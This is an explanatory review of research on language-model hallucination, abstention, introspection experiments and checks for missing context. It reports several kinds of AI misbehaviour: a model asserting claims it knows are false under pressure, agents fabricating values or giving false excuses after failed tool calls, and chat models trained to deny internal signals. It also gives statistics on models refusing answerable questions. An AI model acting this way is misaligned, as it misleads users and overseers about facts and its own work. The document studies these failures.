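A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. The lowest rate in the September standings was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined to answer almost every question. The rate also doesn't measure whether a model declined the right questions.

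System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, describe similar trade-offs. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But it also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions without tools less often than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. The same card describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert harmless claims that it knows to be false. A test of factual recall doesn't detect this tendency to lie.

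### Training a model to abstain

Training can change how often a model declines to answer without making it better at choosing which questions to decline. The earlier model, which gave 90% confidence to half of its 100 answers and 30% to the other half, shows how this affects the index. If it answers everything, it gets 50 right and 50 wrong, and its index is 0. If training makes it decline the 50 low-confidence questions, it loses 10 correct answers and avoids 40 wrong ones, and the index rises to 30. If training then makes it also decline 20 randomly chosen high-confidence questions, it loses about 16 more correct answers and avoids only 4 wrong ones, and the index falls to 18.

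On a benchmark that counts only correct answers, both changes lower the score, the first from 50% to 40% and the second to 24%. But a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would not be very useful either, says Kate Soule, a manager at IBM, in the company's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*. She says developers need rewards that help them choose a balance between answering and abstaining.

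Models differ greatly in how many correct answers they lose by abstaining. GPT-5-mini lost few on SimpleQA, because nearly all the guesses that replaced its abstentions were wrong. The refusal training of Cheang and colleagues lost many more, because the model also refused nearly three in ten of the questions it would have answered correctly. The change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 looks like a greater willingness to answer, since correct and incorrect answers rose together.

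How often a model abstains also depends on its stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of models saved after each stage. Training after pretraining generally increased abstention, though not on questions with missing details. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, reduced it, as would be expected if only right answers are rewarded. Confident errors also limit abstention, because no reasonable threshold will make a model decline when it is 95% confident in a wrong answer.

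### Self-observation or a judgement about difficulty

When a model correctly declines to name Orla Tenniswood's birthplace, it may have detected that it has nothing stored about her. Or it may have learned that people usually can't answer questions about obscure botanists. The model's answer would be the same in both cases, but the second explanation requires no access to its own state. The results with Wikipedia page views showed that an outsider can predict many errors from how well known a person is.

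Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, depends on the context as well as the question. When they asked their largest model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. However, any competent reader of the same prompt would also have become more confident, so the rise alone doesn't show that the model can assess its own knowledge.

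To separate the explanations, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, of the same design and roughly equal ability. A's training data repeated a high-quality collection of text four times. B's included it once, mixed with a larger amount of ordinary web text. They trained each model to estimate P(IK) from its own record of correct answers, then looked at trivia questions that only one of the two could answer.

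| Trivia questions | Mean estimate by A | Mean estimate by B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A could answer | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B could answer | 0.408 | 0.477 |

The two models' averages moved in opposite directions from one row to the other, so each model's estimates depended partly on something specific to that model. If both had estimated only general difficulty, their averages would have risen or fallen together. The difference was only about 6 percentage points, though, and could have come from the training examples. For instance, if B's web text had made it good at questions about films, B could have learned to give high estimates for films without detecting whether it had stored a particular answer.

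Kadavath and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment by training each model to predict the other's successes as well as its own. Both models reached an AUROC of 0.863 when predicting A's successes. When predicting B's, B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846. B may have been the better learner, but averaging the two comparisons cancels out a constant advantage of that kind and leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for the model that predicts its own successes. Ashuach and colleagues later found a similarly modest advantage when they compared probes on questions that only one of two models could answer.

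The same design would work for a plain "I don't know". Researchers would train a second model of similar ability on the first model's record of right and wrong answers. Both models would then predict which new questions the first could answer, and researchers would score only the questions on which the two models' knowledge differs. If the second model predicted as well as the first, the first model's "I don't know" would be only a judgement that an outsider could also make. Such a judgement would fail when a model lacks a fact that most similar models have, or has one that most lack.

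If the first model did better, its answers would contain private information, but this would not prove that the model was observing itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals depend on whether it recognises a name, and failing to recognise one could make "I don't know" more likely without the model forming any description of its own state.

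## Do introspection experiments show that a model can observe its own state?

Some models can detect a state that researchers have planted in their activations, although they often miss it. This does not show that a model can observe that it is making something up, because an invented answer arises without anyone planting it and may be an ordinary state for the model.

### Four criteria

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's statement about itself as introspective if it meets four criteria. Suppose a model says that Orla Tenniswood, the made-up botanist, was born in Kendal, and then adds "I was guessing".

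1. Accuracy. The statement must be true, so the model must really have had no birthplace stored.
2. Grounding. The statement must depend causally on the state it describes. If the model had known the birthplace, it would have said something else. A model can describe itself correctly as a language model just because its developers trained it to, which fails this criterion.
3. Internality. The influence must not pass through the model's own output. If the model rereads its sentence and finds it implausible, it has done nothing that another reader couldn't do.
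4. Metacognitive representation. The model must first represent the fact about itself internally (here, that it is guessing) and derive the statement from that. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and ask what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become the likeliest next word.

Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

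The third criterion is close to privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines strictly. A model has privileged access to a quantity if an observer who knows only the input and output texts cannot reliably work it out, but the model can, because its internal states encode it.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access without changing any activations. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were more accurate.

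In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept this as privileged access but not as introspection in a strong sense. Binder and colleagues themselves note that the model may be simulating its own answer. Asked whether its reply to a question would start with a vowel, it could work out the reply as usual and check the first letter. The second model would work out a different reply. Simulation would be little help against fabrication, because a model that simulates its answer about Tenniswood gets "Kendal" again, with no more indication than before that the town is a guess.

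Another dispute concerns sampling temperature, a number T that controls how random a model's word choices are. The program divides the model's score z for each token by T before it converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.73 at a temperature of 2. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Aoki and colleagues summarise a later experiment in which Song and colleagues (2025) varied the kind of sentence they requested. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the true setting, and when asked for a "factual" one, it reported a low temperature. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence estimated the temperature just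 as well.

These reports fail the internality criterion because the model inferred the temperature from its own text. It could hardly have inferred it any other way, because the program applies the temperature after the last layer, so the setting can affect later activations only by influencing which words the program picks.

Song and colleagues also compared models' grammaticality judgements with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

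### Planting a concept

Tests based on text leave open what the model's internal state really was. Lindsey avoids this problem by creating the state, with a method called concept injection:

1. Find the activation pattern for a concept. The model reads "Tell me about bread", and the program records the activation just before the reply. It then subtracts the average activation for many other words, which leaves a list of numbers that represents bread.
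2. Explain the experiment to the model. The prompt says that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and that they will do so in some trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.
3. Inject the pattern. While the model reads the question and replies, the program steers it with the bread pattern, at one layer and a chosen strength.
4. Grade the reply. A second model counts a success only if the reply is coherent, claims to detect something, names the right concept, and makes the claim before it mentions the concept. A model that had already started to talk about bread could otherwise notice this from its own text.
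5. Repeat the trial without an injection to count false alarms.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. The injections did not make it say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer is no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

Some of the failures resemble fabrications that a model encodes but does not mention. When injected with the pattern for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything, but the pattern still changed its words: "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In other trials, the model reported the injection only after it had written the word.

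Success also depended heavily on the explanation given to the model. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested that Opus had detected the planted concept. This lower rate is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because users who ask about a botanist's birthplace don't warn the model that something may be wrong with its activations.

### Detecting that something is unusual

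Naming an injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than detecting the injection, because adding the pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model notices. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examined the two abilities separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, at many layers and strengths.

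Both models often claimed to detect a thought without being able to identify it. At the layer where detection worked best, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, counting only coherent replies. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of cases at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the planted concept, one would expect wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "cake" for bread.

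Three further experiments also suggest that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is, while the continuing injection pushes it towards the right word. When the model's earlier turn already contained the concept word, its naming of the concept improved by up to 18 percentage points, but its detection of the injection by at most 11. When the injection stopped before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but at middle and late layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

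Qwen's reports of injections call for caution, because at many layers it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so of itself. Even at a layer and strength where its reports about itself stood out, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time it said yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate for its own injections, so Qwen does seem to detect some injections at those layers.

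### Reports that an outsider could match

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set two conditions for introspection. A report must rest on privileged access, and it must come from second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's size exceeds a threshold, which meets only the first condition. The rule would detect injections reliably, but without second-order computation it wouldn't count as monitoring.

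Singh and colleagues first re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. In it, a model reads example sentences, each with a label computed from its own activations, and then has to predict the labels of new sentences. Ji-An and colleagues took success as a sign of introspection. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well or better using only the input to the model's first layer, before the model had computed anything. They also found that when they made the labels arbitrary, no longer matching the meaning of the sentences, the model did hardly better than always choosing the more common label. This second result is weaker evidence, because arbitrary labels may just be harder to learn from a few examples.

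The second case is closer to factual questions. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a false claim, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the activations favoured Paris or Rome, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the models to predict which group each result fell into. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time. A classifier that received only the input patterns for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 48% to 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on how common the names are.

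Such classifiers can't explain concept injection, because the input text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues therefore tested a different explanation, that the model detects anything irregular. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original test, often classified these trials as injections too. When the models had to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and "neither", Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly chose "neither".

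They could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better. For the four open models they discuss in detail, though, a report of an injected thought is at most evidence that something is unusual. Such reports could still be useful for recovery if fabrication also triggers them. A warning whenever a model was about to invent a birthplace would help prevent fabrications, even if the model did not know what caused the warning.

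### What the circuit studies add

The strongest reply to the sceptics comes from researchers who traced how an injection leads to a report. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts and found two stages:

1. The injected pattern activates a large number of features in the layers just after the injection. Each feature contributes only weak evidence, and different concepts activate different ones.
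2. Together, these features suppress a smaller set in later layers, which the researchers call gates. By default, the gates push the model to answer "No". When they are weak enough, the model can report an injection.

When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, in which features for known names suppress a default refusal.

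The mechanism develops after pretraining. The base version of Gemma reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo-3.1-32B, real detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce it.

Later training also seems to hide part of the ability. Macar and colleagues suspected that chat models learn to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction that controls refusals. The table compares the results with those of the earlier studies, but it is not a ranking because the studies used different strengths and layers.

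| Study and model | Detected | Detected and named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | up to 54% | up to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | up to 32% | up to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma3-27B, weaker injection | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| The same, without the refusal direction | 64% | 24% | 7% |

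Lederman and Mahowald found further evidence of suppression. When their models answered "no", the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more than they did without an injection, and the late layers reversed this. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its activations contain no signal.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that a model can't pass just by tending to say "yes". The prompt lists ten labelled words. The program injects a pattern at one of them or at none, and the model must give the affected word's label or answer "none". Only the first token of the reply counts, so the model can't use clues from text it has already written. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The table shows averages over six kinds of labels, with the range in brackets.

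| Model | Found the right position | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% (27–72%) | 37% (3–87%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% (44–65%) | 11% (3–27%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% (39–84%) | 12% (0–50%) |

These rates are well above chance, but they would be lower for typical concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials. False alarms are also far more common than in Lindsey's experiment, especially for LLaMA.

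Two small groups of attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, produce the answers. A group of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influence which position it reports. To separate these roles, Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at a second position. The models named the second position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%.

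Zou and colleagues argue that detecting a change inside the network is introspective under Lindsey's criteria, even if it works by detecting anomalies. They also have some evidence against the broadest version of the objection. When they put the concept word into the list without an injection, the models rarely identified its position, so an odd word in the text does not have the same effect as an injected pattern. However, they did not test prompts like those of Singh and colleagues, which tell the model to be obsessed with something.

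The circuit studies make it hard to dismiss detection as a fluke or a habit of agreeing. They do not establish second-order computation, because we would also expect a plain anomaly detector to contain gates that respond to a sum of weak evidence.

### From a planted state to an invented answer

An injected pattern is unrelated to the rest of the context. Nothing in the prompt concerns bread, for example, so a model can detect the injection by checking whether its state fits what it has read. The invented birthplace "Kendal" does fit, because the question asks for a birthplace and the activations favour English towns. During pretraining, the model also had to predict huge numbers of names and dates it could not have known, so uncertainty about a birthplace must be among its most familiar states. If detection depends on a state being unusual, an invented birthplace may not trigger it.

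In Lindsey's experiment with planted words, the researchers inserted "bread" into Opus's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model called the word an accident. When they also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that word, Opus accepted it as intended. The model apparently checks whether a word matches its earlier activations. An invented "Kendal" would pass this check because the model chose the word based on those activations.

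Models usually miss weak injections, and a natural sign of missing knowledge may be weaker than the injections they notice. Che and Li found a similar gap for refusals, where a feature had a strong effect under steering but little effect at its natural values. Uncertain states may also be harder to report. The concepts that Gemma detected most often had patterns that leaned towards words such as "facts" and "knowledge", while those it missed leaned towards "confused" and "ambiguous". But these patterns were for ordinary nouns, so they are only loosely comparable to the state of a model that is guessing.

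Some states that arise naturally in a model do affect what it says. When Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, its reply depends on features for unfamiliar names, and it declines from the start rather than after reading its own guess. This behavior meets the grounding and internality criteria fairly well. It is less clear whether the "can't answer" features represent a fact about the model or only trigger a polite refusal.

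Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, comes closest to testing reports on natural states. He trained small models to answer questions about their own processing of an earlier word. The models were of a type that sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and some questions asked which expert ranked first. Others asked for the probability of the next token or for the entropy (the spread of the probabilities) in bits:

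$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 0.14 bits if "Paris" has a probability of 0.98 and one other word has the rest, and 4 bits if 16 towns are equally likely. A model that could report an entropy of 4 bits after "born in" would give the user a real but imperfect warning.

Training changes a model's activations, so Geiping remeasured the correct answers at every step. He also gave less weight to questions that a simple lookup table could answer from the word alone. The models learned most of the tasks and could apply them to earlier parts of a conversation, but they failed to report the smallest natural changes accurately. When tiny rounding differences changed which of two nearly tied experts came first, with the text unchanged, the models could only guess between the two.

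The training left the models' honesty and truthfulness broadly unchanged, so learning to report such states did not by itself make them fabricate less. Geiping did not test whether the models could report that a particular answer was invented.

A model that could report a state might still be unable to change it. Aoki and colleagues had models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and, after each turn, gave them a score based on a hidden reading of their activations. The models had to find out how to raise the score without changing the text. Four models showed no reliable control. In the researchers' main example, the reading rose about as much with random scores as with real ones.

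### An experiment on natural fabrications

To test reports on fabrications directly, researchers would need a recalled answer and an invented one with exactly the same text. They could get them as follows:

1. Invent 10,000 people, each with an occupation and a birthplace chosen at random from 20 towns. Train two copies of an open model on all the names and occupations, but train each copy on the birthplaces of a different half. Both copies then recognise everyone, so recognition cannot give the answer away.
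2. Ask both copies where each person was born, and keep the cases in which they name the same town. One copy has recalled it and the other has guessed it. With 20 towns, this should give about 500 pairs.
3. Ask each copy whether it recalled or guessed the town. A reader of the text alone would have an AUROC of 0.5, because the two texts are identical.
4. Fit a probe to activations recorded before that question. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking a model for a rating can shift the very state the rating is about.
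5. In separate trials, ask before the copy answers, to find out whether the report could be timely.

Every guess in these pairs matches the assigned birthplace, so a grader would mark it correct. The test would therefore measure fabrication rather than falsehood. If the probe did well while the copies' own reports stayed near 0.5, the copies would contain a signal that they could not report. Researchers could then train the copies to report it, as Geiping did with entropy, and test them with questions about people left out of that training.

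Even if the copy's reports were accurate, it might have access to its state at the time of the answer, or it might just try to recall the birthplace again. To find out which, researchers could replace the guessing copy's activations from its answer with those of the copy that knew, without directly changing how it processes the later question. If the report changed to "recalled", it would depend on the earlier state. Researchers could also check whether the same parts of the network produce the answer and the report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) did this for preferences that models had acquired in training, and found more overlap in models that described their preferences accurately.

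A second attempt at recall would not be introspection, but it would be nearly as useful to a user. One weakness of the design is that facts added in brief training may leave different traces from those learned in pretraining, so a positive result would need to be checked using facts about real people.

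## Can a system notice missing information before the model answers?

A system can often detect, before a model answers, that the text supplied to it lacks information the answer needs, though even the best checks make many mistakes. On six sets of questions, a small program that read only the question and the documents ranked documents containing the answer above those without it about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such checks help least when a document is false or looks complete but isn't.

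### Comparing the question with the text

A context gap occurs when the text supplied to a model lacks information that the answer requires. It is easier to detect than a coming fabrication because it depends only on the question and the text, and a person, a program or a second model can inspect both. To predict whether a model will invent Orla Tenniswood's birthplace, researchers have to estimate what the model has stored, which nobody can look up.

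Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant when the refund period for a purchase ends. The system searches the shop's documents and finds a policy allowing refunds on all items within 30 days of purchase. Before the model answers, the system lists the facts required to answer and looks for each one in the text.

| Required fact | In the text? |
|---|---|
| Whether the item qualifies | Yes, the policy covers all items |
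| Length of the period | Yes, 30 days |
| When the period starts | Yes, on the day of purchase |
| Date of purchase | No |

Without this check, the model might write "Your refund period ends on 2 April", which combines a real rule with an invented date. With it, the system has three options:

1. Answer. If the text also includes an order confirmation dated 3 March, the system adds 30 days and gives 2 April.
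2. Search again. If the shop keeps order records, the system looks up the purchase date there.
3. Ask. If there is nothing left to search, it asks the customer for the date. It can still state the 30-day rule.

The last option gives part of the answer and withholds the rest. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) evaluates models on questions where they should answer some parts and decline others. *CLADE* (2026) deals with passages that narrow the answer without settling it. If an email showed only that the customer bought the item in March, the period would end between 31 March and 30 April. A check that labels text only as sufficient or insufficient would discard that range.

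### How often models answer without the facts

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a text sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would make the text sufficient.

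They labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand and tested whether models could reproduce the labels. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the labels, making about eight errors. Its instructions, which resembled the refund check, told it to list smaller questions, including any about hidden assumptions or arithmetic, then answer them and give its verdict.

The table shows how five models from 2024 answered the same questions. The first three columns of figures cover the 52 questions with insufficient text.

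| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Wrong when the text was sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made few errors when the text had enough information to answer the question but many when it didn't, so a check for missing information would help it a lot. Gemma also made many errors when the text was sufficient, and the check can't prevent those.

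A system that declined to answer whenever the text was insufficient would lose many correct answers. On larger sets of questions, the stronger models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases, sometimes because they knew the missing fact from training and sometimes because the question had only two possible answers. Joren and colleagues used a simple statistical model to combine the sufficiency label with the language model's own confidence rating into a score, and the system answered only when the score was above a chosen threshold. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions it answered by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. It did not help Gemma on the hardest set, where the fitted weight of the sufficiency label was zero.

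They also tried to train the smaller model Mistral 7B to decline questions. They used 2,000 training questions and changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 that came with insufficient text. On one test, the share of questions the model declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2% after the training, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

### A check that runs before the model

Telling a model to decline is not enough either. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient documents, and they refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient documents.

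Chen and colleagues built a separate program, RINSE, to judge whether the documents are sufficient before the model answers. They tested it on insufficient documents that still look relevant. In one example, the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. The sufficient set contains one passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another giving his year of birth. In the insufficient set, a passage about an award the film won replaces the second one. Tests can be far too easy when the unanswerable questions are unrelated to the passage. On one dataset, counting the words shared by question and passage separated answerable from unrelated questions with a score of 0.993, but the score was only 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were about the passage's own topic.

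RINSE produces three scores. The first measures whether some passage matches each part of the question, and the second whether any passage contains a phrase that could be the answer. The third comes from the activations of a model with 1.5 billion parameters as it reads the question and the passages together. The program puts the scores on a common scale and adds them:

$$s(q,E) = \sum_{r=1}^{3} \frac{h_r(q,E) - c_r(|E|) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

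Here h is the raw score for question q and documents E. The term c corrects for the number of passages, because longer collections tend to score higher. The terms μ and σ are the average and spread of the corrected scores in training.

RINSE had an average score of 0.837 for ranking sufficient documents above insufficient ones. GPT-6 Luna, a current OpenAI model given Joren and colleagues' prompt, scored 0.784. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Luna because it could answer only yes or no. Luna gave both sets of documents the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, and each tie counted as half. RINSE is also much cheaper to run, typically taking 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor.

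RINSE helped less in use than its ranking score might suggest. When it decided whether to pass a question to the 12 models, the share of insufficient cases they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient cases they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. For 100 questions of each kind, that is about 12 fewer unsupported answers and eight fewer supported ones.

One of the six datasets consists of invented news, so no model can know the answers from training. On this dataset, RINSE scored 0.773, while four methods that judge a model's answer after it is written scored between 0.503 and 0.520, hardly better than guessing. Those four methods used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better. At least for small models, confidence in an answer is a poor sign that the documents support it.

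### Acting on a gap

Some models detect that information is missing and answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, searched the written reasoning of two models for signs that they had detected a missing premise. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, had raised the abstention rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on such questions from 21.1% to 63.6%, but the model detected the missing premise in 77.8% of cases. These rates imply that it answered at least 18% of the questions where it had detected the problem.

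Gu and colleagues then trained models to write a verdict, "answerable" or "unanswerable", before solving the problem. After writing "unanswerable", the models have to stop and decline. They earn 1 point for declining an incomplete question or solving a complete one, and −1 for declining a complete one. They earn a further reward when the verdict and the final response agree. The trained models declined in nearly all cases where they noticed a gap, but a separate check would still be useful for the gaps they missed.

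### Deciding when to search

The simplest policy is to search once for every question. The model then doesn't need to detect missing information, but the search doesn't reveal it either. Chen and colleagues point out that a search by meaning always returns its closest matches, even if the collection doesn't contain the answer. A single search can also miss facts that become relevant only later in a long answer.

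Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced a method called FLARE that searches during the writing. The model drafts its next sentence, and the program looks at the probability of each token in the draft:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} \hat{s}_t & \text{if every token has a probability of at least } \theta \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program keeps the draft ŝ if no token's probability falls below the threshold θ. Otherwise it searches, and the model writes a new sentence s with the results in its prompt. Searching for the draft itself can bring up misleading pages if the draft contains an error, such as the wrong university for Joe Biden. FLARE therefore removes the doubtful words from the query or turns them into a question, such as which university Biden attended.

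With a threshold of 0.4, FLARE would search before accepting "Kendal", which had a probability of 0.06, as Tenniswood's birthplace. It would not search if a model wrongly gave "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace with a probability of 0.9. On four tasks with a version of GPT-3.5, FLARE matched or beat policies that search once or at fixed intervals. In tests by Chen and colleagues, its signal scored only 0.581 at recognising insufficient documents, though with a much smaller model and on a task it was not designed for.

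In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to request searches by writing a special token. They first asked GPT-4 whether web documents would help with various requests, and trained a smaller model to imitate its judgements. The smaller model added search tokens to a large set of example answers, and the final model learned from these when to write them. It learned which kinds of request usually need documents, rather than which facts it lacked, so it would probably search for any botanist's birthplace, even one it knew. It also learned to grade the passages it retrieved. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, Self-RAG scored 0.746, the best of the earlier methods.

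Many newer systems use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to search. The model can write a query at any point in its reasoning, and training rewards it for a correct final answer. Chen and colleagues object to using such rewards to teach abstention, because a correct answer from memory earns the same reward as one that the documents support. The same objection applies to teaching a model when to search. A model can also search too much, and one remedy in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) is to have it first judge whether the question can be answered at all.

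| Policy | What starts a search | Does the model have to notice its own gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Always search | Every question | No |
| FLARE | A low-probability token in a draft | Not in words, but its probabilities must reflect the gap |
| Self-RAG | A trained token | Partly, since it imitates judgements about kinds of request |
| Learned search policy | A query written by the model | Yes |
| Separate sufficiency check | A required fact missing from the text | No |

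In an undated essay, astral100, which describes itself as an AI agent, argues that a model should never decide for itself when to check its memory. In its view, the process that should trigger the lookup is the same one that fabricates, so the surrounding program has to force the lookup. It supports this with self-reports from three agents, which are weak evidence. The training results of Gu and colleagues suggest that the position is too strong for gaps a model can see in its text, though it is more plausible for gaps the text does not show.

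### When an agent loses earlier text

Such gaps are common in agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the program running the agent either cuts off the oldest text or replaces it with a summary (compaction). According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction reduces the number of tokens by 90% to 99%.

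*KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument for why the summary cannot reveal what it lost. Two different histories can have the same summary:

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2$$

If the summary of a conversation mentions only a question about refunds, the agent can't tell whether the customer gave the purchase date. A check can still find that the date is missing from the summary, but the agent may then ask for a date the customer has already given. If the program keeps the full history on disk, it can search it before asking.

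*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested whether Claude would invent facts that a summary had dropped. The model received 2,000 facts about drugs, which were then summarized to about 1/37 of their length. When asked about 20 of them, it got 40% right, reported the other 60% as lost and gave no wrong answers. With only 20 questions, the true rate of wrong answers could be as high as 14%. The questions also asked directly for the lost facts, which makes it easy to notice that they are missing. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), agents that had lost information often repeated earlier work until their budget ran out.

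Lost instructions are harder to detect than lost facts. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that performance hardly changed whether compaction started at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, partly because agents can reread their files. But a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it. If a user had said "never email customers directly", nothing in a later task would show that the rule was missing, so a list of required facts would not include it.

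Some agents also keep notes between conversations. *HaluMem* (2025) tests separately for errors in writing notes, updating them and answering from them. An invented purchase date in a note would pass a sufficiency check, because the date would appear to be known.

### Empty and incomplete tool results

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured fabrication after failed tool calls more directly in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, then forced the model to call the tool and made sure the result was unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, repeated a garbled value as the answer, or gave a false reason for not having a value, such as a privacy policy.

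| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| "OK", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "OK", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| "OK", without the field that holds the value | 14.0% |
| "OK", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "OK", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| A declared error or timeout | 0.0% |

The overall rate was 14.10%. It fell to 0.87% when the instructions required the model to state, on a line before its answer, whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. Telling the model to verify the result, without naming a way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 6.54%. Retrieval failed in every test case, so these figures don't measure how often the status line would make a model reject a good result.

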